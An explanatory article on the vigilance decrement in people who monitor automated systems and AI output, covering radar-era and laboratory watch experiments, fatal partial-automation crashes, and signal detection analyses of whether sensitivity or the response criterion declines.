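# The vigilance decrement in people who monitor automated systems and AI output

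## What monitoring for rare failures involves and how it is measured

The vigilance decrement is the tendency of people who watch for rare events to detect fewer of them, or to respond more slowly, the longer they watch. Researchers first studied it in military radar operators during the Second World War. It matters wherever people monitor automated systems for mistakes, which now includes partly automated cars, control rooms, and offices where people check the text, code and decisions that artificial intelligence (AI) systems produce.

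A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, illustrates what monitoring for rare failures involves. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system was on its second loop of an established test route. It had one operator at the wheel, who was supposed to take control in emergencies the system could not handle. The system had been driving for about 19 minutes when a woman pushing a bicycle started across the road, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the crash, found that the system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her first as a vehicle and later as an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never predicted her path correctly. About 6 seconds before impact, the operator looked down toward her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked up about 1 second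 before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car struck and killed the pedestrian. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

### Basic terms

The Tempe operator had a vigilance task, which means watching a stream of events over a long period for rare, unpredictable ones that need a response. These rare events are called critical signals, and examples include a system failure, a cancer on a mammogram or a wrong figure in an AI-written summary. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) defines vigilance as the ability to monitor the environment and detect rare but critical stimuli. It distinguishes vigilance from arousal and alertness, which are general states of readiness not directed at anything in particular, so a person can be wide awake and still monitor badly.

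The event rate is how many events per minute the monitor must inspect, whether or not they are critical signals. Prevalence is the share of inspected events that are critical signals. The two are easy to confuse because experimenters often change both at once. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter, gives 5 events per minute (300 per hour) as a typical slow schedule and 30 per minute (1,800 per hour) as a faster one. If each hour contains 18 critical signals, prevalence is 6% on the slow schedule and 1% on the fast one, so an experimenter who speeds up the display without adding signals also lowers prevalence.

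The vigilance decrement is the fall in detections, or the slowing of responses, as time on a vigilance task increases. A monitor who misses four in ten signals in both the first and last five minutes of a watch performs poorly but shows no decrement. Researchers test for a decrement by dividing the watch into blocks and comparing early blocks with late ones.

### Three reasons for a missed failure

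Time on task is the oldest explanation for missed signals. In the Second World War, British airborne radar observers searched their screens for German submarines on long flights over the Bay of Biscay. They were thoroughly trained and had good reason to try hard, yet they missed more of the blips that indicated submarines as the watch went on. The psychologist Norman Mackworth later reproduced this decline in the laboratory with a clock-like display.

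Rarity can make people miss a larger share of critical signals, however long they have been on task. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners. These searches also differ from a radar watch, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* explains. A radar blip vanishes, so an observer who looks away for a moment misses it, whereas a mammogram stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. A radiologist who misses a cancer has therefore usually had the chance to look longer.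 In this respect, checking a finished AI-written document is like reading a mammogram, while supervising a moving car is like watching a radar screen.

Trust also affects monitoring, because a system that has worked well gives people little reason to keep checking it. Checking an automated system less than its failures warrant is called automation complacency. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes a driver in San Antonio, Texas, whose Ford was steering itself and controlling its own speed on a highway at night. The driver was still responsible for watching the road. The car ahead changed lanes abruptly to avoid a stationary Honda, and the Ford hit the Honda at about 75 miles per hour, with no recorded braking or steering by either the driver or the system. The Honda's driver died. Investigators found that the Ford driver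 had been distracted by the car's infotainment screen and had relied too heavily on the automation. The driver's few brief glances at the road had been enough to reset the distraction alarm's timer.

A single miss cannot show which of these causes was at work. The Tempe operator had been monitoring for 19 minutes, on a route where emergencies were rare, in a car that had just completed a loop. All three explanations fit, and so does distraction by the television show. The NTSB called her prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. Marc Green disputes that label in *Death By Uber 4*, an essay on his website. He attributes the miss to a loss of vigilance that the vehicle's 72 routine completions of the route made inevitable, and he objects that "complacency" is folk psychology that places the fault in the operator's mind. One crash cannot settle the disagreement. A miss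 can also happen by chance, since a monitor who catches 80% of critical signals when she is freshest still misses one in five before her performance declines.

Repeated observations can separate the effects of time on task, rarity and trust. An experimenter can isolate time on task by keeping prevalence constant and comparing early with late performance, and can isolate rarity by varying prevalence while keeping the session length the same. Trust is harder to isolate, because a reliable system is by definition one that rarely fails. One approach is to show two groups the same failure at the same point in the session after they have had different experiences of the system.

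### Signal detection theory

Counting misses also doesn't show why a monitor missed a failure. It may have looked no different from normal operation, or it may have looked slightly odd and she decided not to report it. Signal detection theory, which began in the study of the senses, treats the ability to distinguish signals from non-signals and the willingness to report them separately.

Suppose a reviewer checks AI-drafted replies to customers to flag factual errors. Each reply seems more or less suspicious to her. Faulty replies seem more suspicious than accurate ones on average, but the two groups overlap because some accurate replies read oddly and some faulty ones read well. She flags any reply that exceeds a certain level of suspicion. Flagging a faulty reply is a hit, and passing one is a miss. Flagging an accurate reply is a false alarm, and passing one is a correct rejection. Her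 hit rate is the share of faulty replies she flags, and her false alarm rate is the share of accurate replies she flags.

Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average suspiciousness of the faulty replies and that of the sound ones. It measures how well she can tell them apart. The response criterion, c, is the position of her cut-off, that is, how much evidence she requires before she flags a reply. A higher c means fewer flags of both kinds. Researchers calculate the two from the hit rate and the false alarm rate:

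d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z takes a percentage and gives the point on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the average, below which that percentage of the curve lies. Half the curve lies below the average, so z(50%) is 0. About 84% lies below a point one standard deviation above the average, so z(84%) is about 1, and z(16%) is about −1. The formulas assume that suspiciousness follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups.

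Suppose the reviewer reads 1,000 replies, 100 of them faulty. She flags 80 of the faulty replies and 45 of the 900 sound ones, so her hit rate is 80% and her false-alarm rate is 5%. Since z(80%) is about 0.842 and z(5%) is about −1.645, d′ is 0.842 + 1.645, or about 2.49. The criterion is −½ × (0.842 − 1.645), or about 0.40. The averages for faulty and sound replies are therefore about two and a half standard deviations apart, and her cut-off is 0.40 standard deviations to the strict side of their midpoint.

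Suppose her hit rate falls to 65% later in the day. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, point out that a fall in hits can come from lower sensitivity, in which case false alarms rise, or from a stricter criterion, in which case they fall. A third possibility is a run of lapses, moments when the monitor is not processing the display and so misses even an obvious signal. The table shows what each change would look like on its own.

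| Situation | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the day | 80% | 5.0% | 2.49 | 0.40 |
| She tells faulty from sound less well | 65% | 11.7% | 1.57 | 0.40 |
| She demands more evidence before flagging | 65% | 1.8% | 2.49 | 0.86 |
| She lapses for just under a fifth of the replies | 65% | 4.1% | 2.13 | 0.68 |

All three changes produce the same hit rate. Lapses shift both d′ and c, even though between lapses she reads as well as before and applies the same standard. An analyst who had only these two indices could easily mistake the lapses for a mix of poorer perception and greater caution.

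The method also needs false alarms, and people on a classic vigilance task often make hardly any. If the false alarm rate starts near zero, it has almost no room to fall, and Skinner and Giesbrecht note that a stricter criterion then looks the same as a loss of sensitivity. At exactly zero, z has no finite value. They suggest starting from a task in which images appear one after another, most for 800 milliseconds and about one in ten for 1,120, and the person responds only to the longer ones. Detections fall within about three minutes, so a researcher can run many watches in one session. Instructions or rewards could encourage people to respond more freely and so produce enough false alarms, though Skinner and Giesbrecht knew of no published study that had done this with the task.

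The same arithmetic helps explain why rarity matters. If only 10 of the 1,000 replies are faulty and the reviewer keeps her original rates, she flags 8 faulty replies and about 50 sound ones, so only about one flag in seven is right. A reviewer who notices this has some reason to flag fewer replies, which raises both her criterion, c, and her number of misses. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, treat the prevalence effect as this kind of shift in criterion.

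Rarity also makes performance hard to measure in real work. Of every 1,000 women who attend breast screening in North America, three or four have cancer. A radiologist who has read 1,000 cases has therefore had only three or four chances to detect one, and each miss lowers the hit rate by at least 25 percentage points. Comparing the first half hour of a shift with the last requires far more cases and a later check for missed cancers.

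### What different kinds of evidence can settle

The EU AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to monitor it for anomalies and remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output (European Commission, *Article 14*, consolidated text). The high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products (European Commission, *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*). *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as both monitoring a system and intervening when necessary. Intervention depends on monitoring because an overseer has to notice a failure before responding to it.

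Laboratory watch-keeping experiments give the cleanest evidence on whether detection falls with time and how fast, because the experimenter knows where every critical signal is and can hold prevalence steady. But the experiments are artificial, and participants are often volunteers who watch simple displays with little at stake. Analyses with signal detection theory can show whether people lose the ability to see signals or become less willing to report them, which is still disputed. Theories of why detection declines matter in practice because a monitor who has run short of mental resources may need a different remedy from one who is bored.

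Experiments with simulated automation let researchers study trust by varying the machine's reliability and observing how closely people check it, often while those people have other work to do. Records of people monitoring systems on the job and accident investigations show what happens to trained staff when the consequences are real, but several causes usually operate at once, and misses that led to no accident may never be discovered.

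Studies of people who check AI output are the most relevant here. Researchers who plant errors know exactly which ones a reviewer missed, but an experiment can reveal a decrement only if it includes a long watch. Some misses may also have causes other than inattention. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people who supervised AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own). Participants tested the agents' work and looked over the results but did not run the check that could have revealed a hidden fault, so looking longer at the same evidence would not have helped them. Their confidence stayed flat across tasks, although their detection of defects varied substantially.

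An AI agent may send a person an approval request before it takes an action, and logs of ordinary use can show how often people grant these requests. A high approval rate alone doesn't show whether people check carefully, because a careful supervisor of a very good agent would also approve almost everything. Interviews and surveys can show how people believe they check requests, which may differ from what they do.

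Trials of countermeasures, such as rest breaks and planted test items (known critical signals that an employer inserts into real work), can show whether detection improves and by how much, but they need to count false alarms as well as hits. If a warning makes the reviewer flag 90% of the faulty replies but also 12% of the sound ones, her d′ is still about 2.46, almost the same as before the warning, because the extra hits came with more false alarms.

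## Laboratory watch-keeping experiments since Mackworth's clock test

*Experimental Studies of Human Vigilance* (Adams, 1963) recounts that when wartime radar operators missed obvious targets, a thorough check of the equipment found no fault, so suspicion fell on the operators' attention. In 1944 Lindsley and his associates confirmed the suspicion with simulated radar screens, on which people missed more signals the longer they watched. Norman Mackworth, whom the Royal Air Force had asked to study the problem, ran the experiments that shaped the field. He wanted to find the best shift length for airborne radar operators.

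### The clock test

Mackworth replaced the radar screen with a simpler display, a 6-inch pointer that moved in a circle over a plain white surface, advancing the same distance every second like the hand of a clock. Occasionally the pointer moved twice the usual distance, and participants had to report this double jump. *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking* (Shalev, 2022) gives the rate as 12 double jumps in 20 minutes, while Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* gives about 12 per half hour. Double jumps therefore made up 1% of movements by the first account and about 0.7% by the second. The longest sessions lasted two hours.

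Detection fell after the first half hour and stayed low. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports a fall of about 10%, followed by a more gradual decline over the remaining hour and a half. Shalev calls the fall drastic. Both descriptions could fit the same data. For example, if a participant caught 85% of the double jumps in the first half hour and 75% in the second, her detection rate would fall by ten percentage points, but her misses would rise by two thirds, from 15 in 100 to 25.

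Mackworth found the decline with sounds as well as visual signals (Klein and Feltmate, 2025, *The vigilance decrement*), so tired eyes cannot be the whole explanation. He also tried rest breaks, a telephoned message, feedback and amphetamine as remedies.

### How quickly detection falls

Comparing performance across half-hour periods cannot show when the decline begins within the first half hour. In *Predicting Human Performance III*, Teichner (1972) tried to establish the time course by pooling 37 studies from the previous two decades, all with simple visual signals. When he plotted every result against time on watch, he found no clear pattern. He thought this was mainly because few researchers had properly measured how well participants could detect the signal before the watch began. He therefore used the best score from the first 30 minutes of each study as its baseline, and grouped studies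 with similar baselines.

Detection fell by about 10 percentage points on average, with half of the loss within 15 minutes and almost all of it within 35. Teichner's later review (1974) is the usual source for the claim that the decline is complete after 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15.

Losses varied a lot around this average, with roughly as many studies above 10 points as below. The method could also have biased the average in either direction. Scores vary by chance from one block of a watch to the next, so anyone who takes the highest early score as the baseline will usually find lower scores later, even if performance hasn't declined. On the other hand, researchers who scored a watch only every 30 minutes would have understated the loss, because their first score already averaged over most of the fall. Teichner wrote that his estimates of the starting levels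 were "undoubtedly in large error".

Measurements over shorter periods show how much the choice of time block matters. Jane Mackworth's 1965 paper *Decision Interval and Signal Detectability in a Vigilance Task* reported detection rates for every ten minutes of an hour's watch. Her participants, who were housewives, sat in separate booths and watched a clock on television monitors. The clock's hand moved continuously, and they had to detect brief pauses, which occurred three times a minute on average. One group saw a plain black face with pauses of 0.25 seconds. Another saw a face with thin white marks at the top and bottom and pauses of 0.17 seconds.

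| Minutes on watch | Plain face, 0.25-second pauses | Two marks, 0.17-second pauses |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 72% | 76% |
| 10–20 | 63% | 69% |
| 20–30 | 57% | 69% |
| 30–40 | 56% | 62% |
| 40–50 | 56% | 59% |
| 50–60 | 59% | 58% |

The group with the plain face lost 15 points in the first half hour and then levelled off, much as would be expected from Teichner's curves. The other group lost 18 points, more than half of them after the first 30 minutes. If Mackworth had reported only half-hour averages, the plain-face group would have seemed to fall from 64% to 57%, less than half the drop in the ten-minute figures.

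Under especially demanding conditions, the decline can begin within the first few minutes. The duration-judging task that Skinner and Giesbrecht recommend, for example, produces a decline in about three minutes. Researchers often prefer such tasks because they are quicker to run, but Shalev considers it an open question whether declines over minutes and over an hour are the same phenomenon. The slower decline may depend on long, boring repetition that a three-minute test doesn't reproduce.

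### Event rate and signal strength

People detect signals more slowly and less accurately when they have to inspect more events per minute, and their performance usually declines more steeply over time. Faster displays usually also have a lower prevalence of signals, but Loeb and Binford (1968), Taub and Osborne (1968) and Parasuraman (1979) each held prevalence equal across event rates. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that performance still got worse as the pace rose. Keeping prevalence at 6% while going from 5 events a minute to 30 requires raising the number of critical signals from 18 an hour to 108. This is strong evidence for an effect of pace itself, because more signals per hour would normally make detection easier.

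The size of the effect on one task is hard to generalize to another. Teichner sorted his 37 studies by event rate, signal rate, signal duration and prevalence, and found no consistent differences. The experiments used different displays and started from different detection rates, and many of the published descriptions were too vague for him to work out the rates. Even if an experiment shows that a faster display harms detection on one task, an employer may not be able to use it to predict how many failures a monitor would miss at a given pace on another.

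The timing of events also affects performance. In most vigilance experiments, events arrive at fixed intervals, such as one every 12 seconds, so participants can rest briefly between them without missing anything. In 1987, Scerbo and his colleagues made the intervals irregular, so participants had to watch continuously. They performed worse than people who saw events at regular intervals.

Strong signals protect against the decline. Corcoran and colleagues had people listen for signals among pulses of sound, and abruptly made the pulses louder midway through the watch. Detections rose and stayed higher for the rest of the session, instead of falling as they usually do. Longer signals also help, though the added benefit shrinks with length and stops at about four seconds.

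An experiment Baker published in 1963 shows how much the duration of a signal can affect detection. Participants watched a clock hand that turned once a second and paused about once every three minutes. When the pauses lasted 0.8 seconds, detection started near 98% and fell by no more than Teichner considered normal for a long watch. When they lasted 0.6 seconds, detection fell about ten points below that normal range, but only at the final measurement. Losses were very large with shorter pauses, and at 0.2 seconds even the starting rate was only 70% to 79%.

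Small changes to a display can make up for a weaker signal. Jane Mackworth added two white marks that gave participants a fixed reference for judging the hand's movement. At the start of the watch, participants detected pauses about as often with the marks as without them, even though the pauses were a third shorter with the marks.

Part of the loss on visual tasks comes from where people look. People who listen for signals generally detect more of them, and perform more steadily, than people who watch for them. Hatfield and Loeb (1968) raised visual detection to the level of auditory detection by placing the display so that participants could not avoid it by looking away. Teichner found the largest losses on tasks that required the eyes to follow a moving pointer or jump between positions. He attributed the extra loss to visual fatigue and suggested that stationary displays give a purer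 measure of vigilance. But many real displays require eye movements, so the larger losses may be closer to what happens at work.

### Uncertainty about when and where

People respond faster to critical signals, and miss a smaller share of them, when the signals are frequent. In several experiments, participants who had trained with frequent signals also did better in a later test than those who had trained with rare ones, whether signals in the test were frequent or rare.

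Researchers disagree about whether the regularity of signals affects the decline. In two experiments from 1959, Baker found a decrement when the gaps between signals varied widely, but none when they varied less. Boulter and Adams suspected that his participants had too little practice to learn the gaps, and that missing a brief signal made them misjudge the gaps further. They gave three groups of 20 people a practice session and then a three-hour watch in which a number appeared on a blank display for five seconds. The gaps averaged 220 seconds in every group, but they were constant for one group, ranged from 120 to 270 seconds for another, and ranged from 15 seconds to 15 minutes for the third. All three groups' responses slowed by about the same amount as the watch went on.

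Later experiments, including one by Adams and Boulter, found faster and more accurate detection with regular signals. This is a difference in overall performance, which can exist even if performance declines at the same rate. The 1963 result is also limited to signals that stay in view for several seconds. Knowing when to look may matter more when a signal is visible for only a fraction of a second. According to Shalev, however, it had no effect on performance in one of Norman Mackworth's conditions, in which he told participants to expect more double jumps while an aircraft on a second display passed through a danger zone.

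Uncertainty about where a signal will appear has clearer effects. When signals can appear in several positions, people detect them less well overall and concentrate on the most likely positions. Adams found a related bias in an experiment with six moving symbols on a large screen. Participants took longer to notice a change in a symbol that had drifted away from the other five, and this delay grew during the session. They had apparently begun to neglect that symbol and watch the other five.

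### Several displays at once

In 1963, Jerison reported that when observers monitored three displays at once, the vigilance decrement began with the first signal instead of after the usual 5 or 10 minutes. This fits the expectation that someone who supervises several machines will tire sooner than someone who watches one.

Adams got nearly the opposite result from a simulated air defence task. Participants watched a 22-inch screen for three hours while symbols representing aircraft moved slowly across it. The critical signal was one symbol's letter changing from G to F for 20 seconds. Some participants reported only the change and the symbol's number. Others also had to judge whether the symbol was above or below the middle of the screen and whether its number was odd or even. Since almost nobody missed a signal, Adams measured how quickly they responded.

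In the first experiment, with 24 participants and six symbols, detection never fell below 96% in any condition. People who only reported changes became slower over the three hours, while people who also made the judgement did not. A second experiment compared 6 symbols with 36, using four groups of 15. The crowded screen made everyone slower but did not make them slow down more over time, and again only the people with the simpler task declined. Extra mental work did not always protect performance. In a later experiment, participants who had to remember the last number shown at each of four positions slowed down during the watch about as much as those who did not.

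Adams concluded that the decrement in complex tasks was small or absent and probably of little practical consequence for most systems. *Vigilance and Target Detection* adds that participants in his experiments still missed many signals. That doesn't fit the figures in his 1963 report, but it may apply to his later work.

The most important difference between the two results is probably how long the signals lasted. Someone watching several displays can look at only one at a time, so she misses a signal that vanishes quickly on another display, but one that lasts 20 seconds will still be there when she looks round. Long signals turn what would have been misses into slow responses. Klein and Feltmate cite an early review that concluded that slower responses and missed signals reflect the same psychological change, so Adams's participants may have undergone a milder form of the usual decline.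 How much a slow response matters depends on the job. A control-room operator may lose nothing by noticing a persistent warning a few seconds late, but the operator in the Tempe crash had less than six seconds in all.

Researchers may also have described similar data in opposite ways. Adams lists a 1957 study by Jerison and Wallis among several multi-display experiments that found no decrement. If detection falls over the first few signals and then stays low, a researcher who averages over long blocks will report no decline, while one who looks at detection signal by signal will see a steep drop at the start.

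Later experiments left the effect of task complexity on the decrement unsettled. Warm and his collaborators found that a more mentally demanding task reduced the decrement. Loeb and his coworkers found that this benefit stopped at a fairly low level of demand, and that harder tasks worsened performance and brought the decrement back.

### Separating rarity from time

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner published the visual search experiment described in the previous section, in which people missed rare targets about four times as often as common ones. The experiment measures an effect of rarity because it compares different prevalences, not early and late performance. In any such comparison, rare targets take longer to collect. An experimenter who wants 20 targets needs 40 images at 50% prevalence and 2,000 at 1%, so participants who see rare targets also spend far longer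 on the task. To rule out fatigue, she would have to compare people after the same number of images, or check whether those who saw rare targets already missed more of them near the start.

A 1969 experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun tested the effects of signal frequency and time on watch. Every two seconds participants saw a row of six discs, and they had to report any row in which one disc was slightly larger than the rest. Between 2% and 36% of the rows contained a larger disc, depending on the condition. Klein and Feltmate report that hits and false alarms both rose as signals became more common, and that both tended to fall as the watch went on. Participants also became more reluctant to report signals over time, and this change was larger when signals were rare. The combination of rare signals and long watches is therefore a concern for people who monitor very reliable systems.

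### From the laboratory to a working watch

These studies give good evidence that time on task alone can reduce detection, but they are much less useful for predicting how many failures an experienced monitor would miss.

One reason is that radar operators practise every day, whereas participants in most of the studies that Teichner reviewed had only a short orientation, with unusually frequent signals, and one or two test sessions. Fisk and Schneider (1981) trained people over several hundred trials until they could spot certain signals with little effort, and detection of those signals then stayed stable throughout the watch. The decline appeared only on tasks that still took deliberate effort. Adams tested people in ten sessions, nine of them on consecutive days, and found that the decline within a session did not get worse from one day to the next. Teichner suspected, however, that motivation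 drops as sessions are repeated, and admitted that he based this on his own experience as a participant.

Teichner also found few data from realistic displays. Only two acceptable data sets came from simulated radar, and neither showed a decline. In one, participants detected fewer than 40% of the signals from the start, and he found little further decline on other displays when detection began that low. Two small data sets cannot show that real radar operators do not suffer a decline, but they make it risky to assume that detection falls as much on a radar screen as on a clock.

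Small numbers of signals make individual results unreliable. If a half hour contains 12 double jumps, each miss lowers a participant's detection rate by more than eight percentage points, which is nearly as much as the average decline in Teichner's review. Researchers therefore have to average over many people, and even group averages can vary widely. Jane Mackworth reported results for two further groups who had done an identical version of her task, and between the 20th and 30th minutes, one detected 62% of the pauses and the other 45%.

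The failures that matter most at work are often much rarer than the signals in these experiments. Norman Mackworth's double jumps made up about 1% of the movements his participants watched, and cancers in breast screening are less than half as common. If a system fails once a week, most two-hour watches contain no failures, so an experimenter who copied that rate would have almost no data on detection. Experimenters have to make failures more frequent to measure detection, but people catch frequent failures more easily. Laboratory hit rates may therefore overstate how well people detect failures in highly reliable systems.

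## Analyses of what declines during a watch

A monitor who catches fewer critical signals late in a watch may have become worse at telling them from ordinary events (lower sensitivity), may be requiring more evidence before she reports one (a stricter response criterion), or may be lapsing more often. Researchers have argued since the early 1960s about how much each of these contributes to the vigilance decrement.

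### What each explanation predicts

When hits and false alarms both fall, the cause could be a stricter criterion or lapses, since either usually reduces false alarms, whereas lower sensitivity raises them.

Very obvious signals make it possible to distinguish between these two. Suppose the reviewer of AI-drafted replies from the first section, whose hit rate fell from 80% to 65%, also sees a few replies with glaring errors, which stand out from sound replies twice as much as ordinary errors do. At the start of the day she flags practically all of them. The table shows how well she catches them later in the day if only one thing has changed.

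| Cause of the fall to 65% | False alarms (5% at first) | Glaring errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Lower sensitivity | rise to 11.7% | 98% |
| Stricter criterion | fall to 1.8% | more than 99% |
| Lapses | fall to 4.1% | 81% |

Only lapses make her miss many glaring errors, because an error she hasn't processed is equally invisible whether it is large or small.

Real data are harder to interpret because several changes can happen at once. Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings* that sensitivity can decline while false alarms either rise or fall. A person whose attention lapses may also occasionally press the response button without having taken in what was on the screen. These responses, which researchers call guesses, add false alarms that have nothing to do with sensitivity or criterion.

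### The first conflicting results

In 1963, Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory published one of the first analyses to apply signal detection theory to a watch. They concluded that people became stricter about reporting signals as time passed and did not lose sensitivity. But as Klein and Feltmate note, detections did not fall during the 1963 experiment, so there was no vigilance decrement to explain.

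In the same year Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor reached the opposite conclusion. Their participants watched a clock hand for occasional pauses, and d′ fell during the watch in several versions of the task. One was a forced-choice version, in which participants had to say which of several options contained the signal, so they couldn't become more reluctant to report one.

That is good evidence that a stricter criterion isn't the whole explanation, but it doesn't rule out lapses. Suppose a participant choosing between two options is right 90% of the time when she is paying attention. If her attention lapses on a tenth of the choices and she guesses, she will be right only 86% of the time, and her computed d′ will fall even though she sees as well as before. In 1963, Harry Jerison and Ronald Pickett suggested studying whether observers were attending to the display at all, but few researchers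 took such lapses into account when they calculated d′.

Broadbent and Gregory ran another experiment in 1965, in which a light flashed every 3.5 seconds and participants had to detect slightly brighter flashes. After every flash they said whether it was a signal and whether they were sure, which provided far more information than occasional button presses. Again, d′ did not fall. Broadbent and Gregory suggested that sensitivity might decline only in tasks that require difficult sensory adjustments. Klein and Feltmate find this unlikely because Mackworth and Taylor had found a decline across easy and hard versions of their task. The d′ values in those versions ranged from about 3 to 1, and Broadbent and Gregory's tasks fell in the middle of that range.

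Event rate looked like a better explanation. In a later experiment, Mackworth used brighter flashes as signals and found that d′ fell when ordinary flashes came quickly but not when they came slowly. When she compared two displays, the clock hand that paused and Norman Mackworth's jumping pointer, d′ fell only with the pausing hand.

By 1970 John Swets, one of the developers of signal detection theory, and Alfred Kristofferson could list more than ten studies that had found no fall in sensitivity. Most of the clear falls came from experiments with Mackworth and Taylor's clock. Swets reviewed about 30 further applications in 1977 and found that a stricter criterion almost always explained at least part of the fall in hits, and often all of it. Where the fall in d′ was statistically significant, it was about 20%.

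### Fast events and comparison from memory

To look for a pattern in these results, Raja Parasuraman and Roy Davies classified vigilance tasks by whether people watched or listened, whether they monitored one source or several, how fast events came, and what kind of comparison each event required.

A clerk checking invoices for overcharging could be making either of the two kinds of comparison that Parasuraman and Davies distinguished. If each invoice shows the agreed price next to the billed price, she can compare the two on the page, which they called a simultaneous task. If the invoice shows only the billed price, she has to remember the agreed price to compare them, which makes it a successive task.

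In his 1979 review, Parasuraman found reliable losses of sensitivity only in tasks that presented about 24 or more events a minute and required people to make comparisons from memory. Even these tasks did not always produce a loss. The losses did not seem to depend on whether people watched or listened, or on how many sources they monitored.

Parasuraman also tested the pattern directly. Four groups listened to sounds for three 15-minute periods. For two groups, each event was a burst of noise, and the signal was a tone hidden in the noise. This was a simultaneous task because listeners could compare the tone with the noise around it. For the other two groups, each event was a tone, and the signal was a slightly louder tone, which listeners could recognize only by remembering the usual loudness. One group on each task heard 15 events a minute and the other heard 30. He doubled the number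 of signals at the faster rate, so prevalence stayed the same.

Hits and false alarms fell in all four groups, but d′ fell only in the group that had to compare fast events from memory. Parasuraman attributed the general fall in responses to a stricter criterion, though lapses could also have contributed.

The two tasks also differed in that only one required people to hear a signal in noise, so a second experiment used pairs of flashing lights for all its tasks. In the memory task, both lights occasionally dimmed slightly. In one simultaneous task, only one light dimmed, so participants could compare it with the other. In the second simultaneous task, a small circle appeared inside one light. Hits fell in all three tasks, but d′ fell only in the memory task.

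This result suggests putting the standard on the screen next to the item, which would be an easy change to monitoring work. But the suggestion assumes that a fall in d′ reflects poorer discrimination, and lapses can also lower d′.

### The 1995 meta-analysis

In 1995, Judi See and colleagues collected 42 studies, published between 1980 and 1992, that had measured sensitivity in adults. The studies covered 138 experimental conditions. Sensitivity fell in the large majority of them, and See and colleagues concluded that the loss was real and occurred in many more situations than researchers had believed.

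They calculated an effect size for each condition where they could:

effect size = (sensitivity in the first period − sensitivity in the last period) ÷ √(mean square error for time)

The mean square error comes from the statistical test of whether performance changed over time. It measures how inconsistently people's scores changed between periods, excluding stable differences between people. The average effect size was 0.71, so sensitivity typically fell by about seven tenths of this variability.

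The effect size of 0.71 is the fall in d′ divided by the square root of the error. The result would be about the same if d′ fell from 2.5 to 2.2 and the square root of the error was 0.42, or if d′ fell by 0.6 and the square root of the error was 0.84. The figure therefore doesn't mean that d′ fell by 0.71 or that people missed 71% more signals. An effect size of this kind shows that a change was fairly consistent across participants, but an employer cannot use it to work out how many failures a monitor will miss.

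See and colleagues also distinguished sensory tasks, in which signals differ physically from ordinary events, from cognitive tasks, which use symbols such as letters and digits. The average effects for sensory tasks only partly fit Parasuraman's pattern.

| Sensory tasks | Slow events | Fast events |
|---|---|---|
| Both things in view | 0.91 (7 conditions) | 0.74 (30 conditions) |
| Comparison from memory | 0.38 (15 conditions) | 0.72 (45 conditions) |

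When people compared items from memory, sensitivity fell more at faster event rates, as Parasuraman had found. But sensitivity also fell when both items were in view, and the largest average loss was in slow tasks of this kind, although that average came from only seven conditions. In a regression analysis, the effect of event rate depended on both the type of comparison and the type of stimulus. As event rate increased, the predicted loss rose steeply from near zero to about 1.0 for sensory comparisons from memory, and it rose to about 0.5 for symbols compared side by side.

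The meta-analysis shows that measured sensitivity usually falls during a watch. But if the measurement method produced the same error in many of the 138 conditions, averaging them can't show that monitors became worse at telling signals from ordinary events.

### How a stricter criterion can look like lost sensitivity

David Thomson, Derek Besner and Daniel Smilek argued in 2016 that a stricter criterion for reporting a signal is often mistaken for a loss of sensitivity. They pointed out that false alarms in many modern vigilance tasks start so close to zero that a stricter criterion lowers only the hits, which makes sensitivity appear to fall.

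To illustrate the size of the error, suppose a monitor can very easily tell signals from ordinary events, with a true d′ of 5 throughout the watch, and her criterion, c, rises from 1.5 to 2.0. According to the formulas in the first section, her hit rate falls from 84% to 69%, and her true false alarm rate falls from about 3 in 100,000 to about 3 in a million. If the early and late periods of the watch each contain 200 ordinary events, she will almost certainly make no false alarms in either.

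Analysts commonly replace zero false alarms with half a false alarm to keep d′ finite. The false-alarm rate is then 0.5/200, or 0.25%, and z(0.25%) is about −2.81. Early in the watch, the computed d′ is z(84%) + 2.81, or about 3.8. Later it is z(69%) + 2.81, or about 3.3.

| | True d′ | True c | Hits | False alarms | Computed d′ | Computed c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 5.0 | 1.5 | 84% | 0 of 200 | 3.8 | 0.90 |
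| Late | 5.0 | 2.0 | 69% | 0 of 200 | 3.3 | 1.15 |

Computed d′ falls by half a point although true d′ hasn't changed. Computed c rises by only half as much as true c, so the analyst would wrongly report a mixture of lower sensitivity and a modest shift in criterion. Fraulini and colleagues raised the same problem in their reply to Thomson, Besner and Smilek. They argued that zero false alarms distort measures of both sensitivity and the criterion, so a low false alarm rate cannot by itself show that the criterion was responsible for the decrement.

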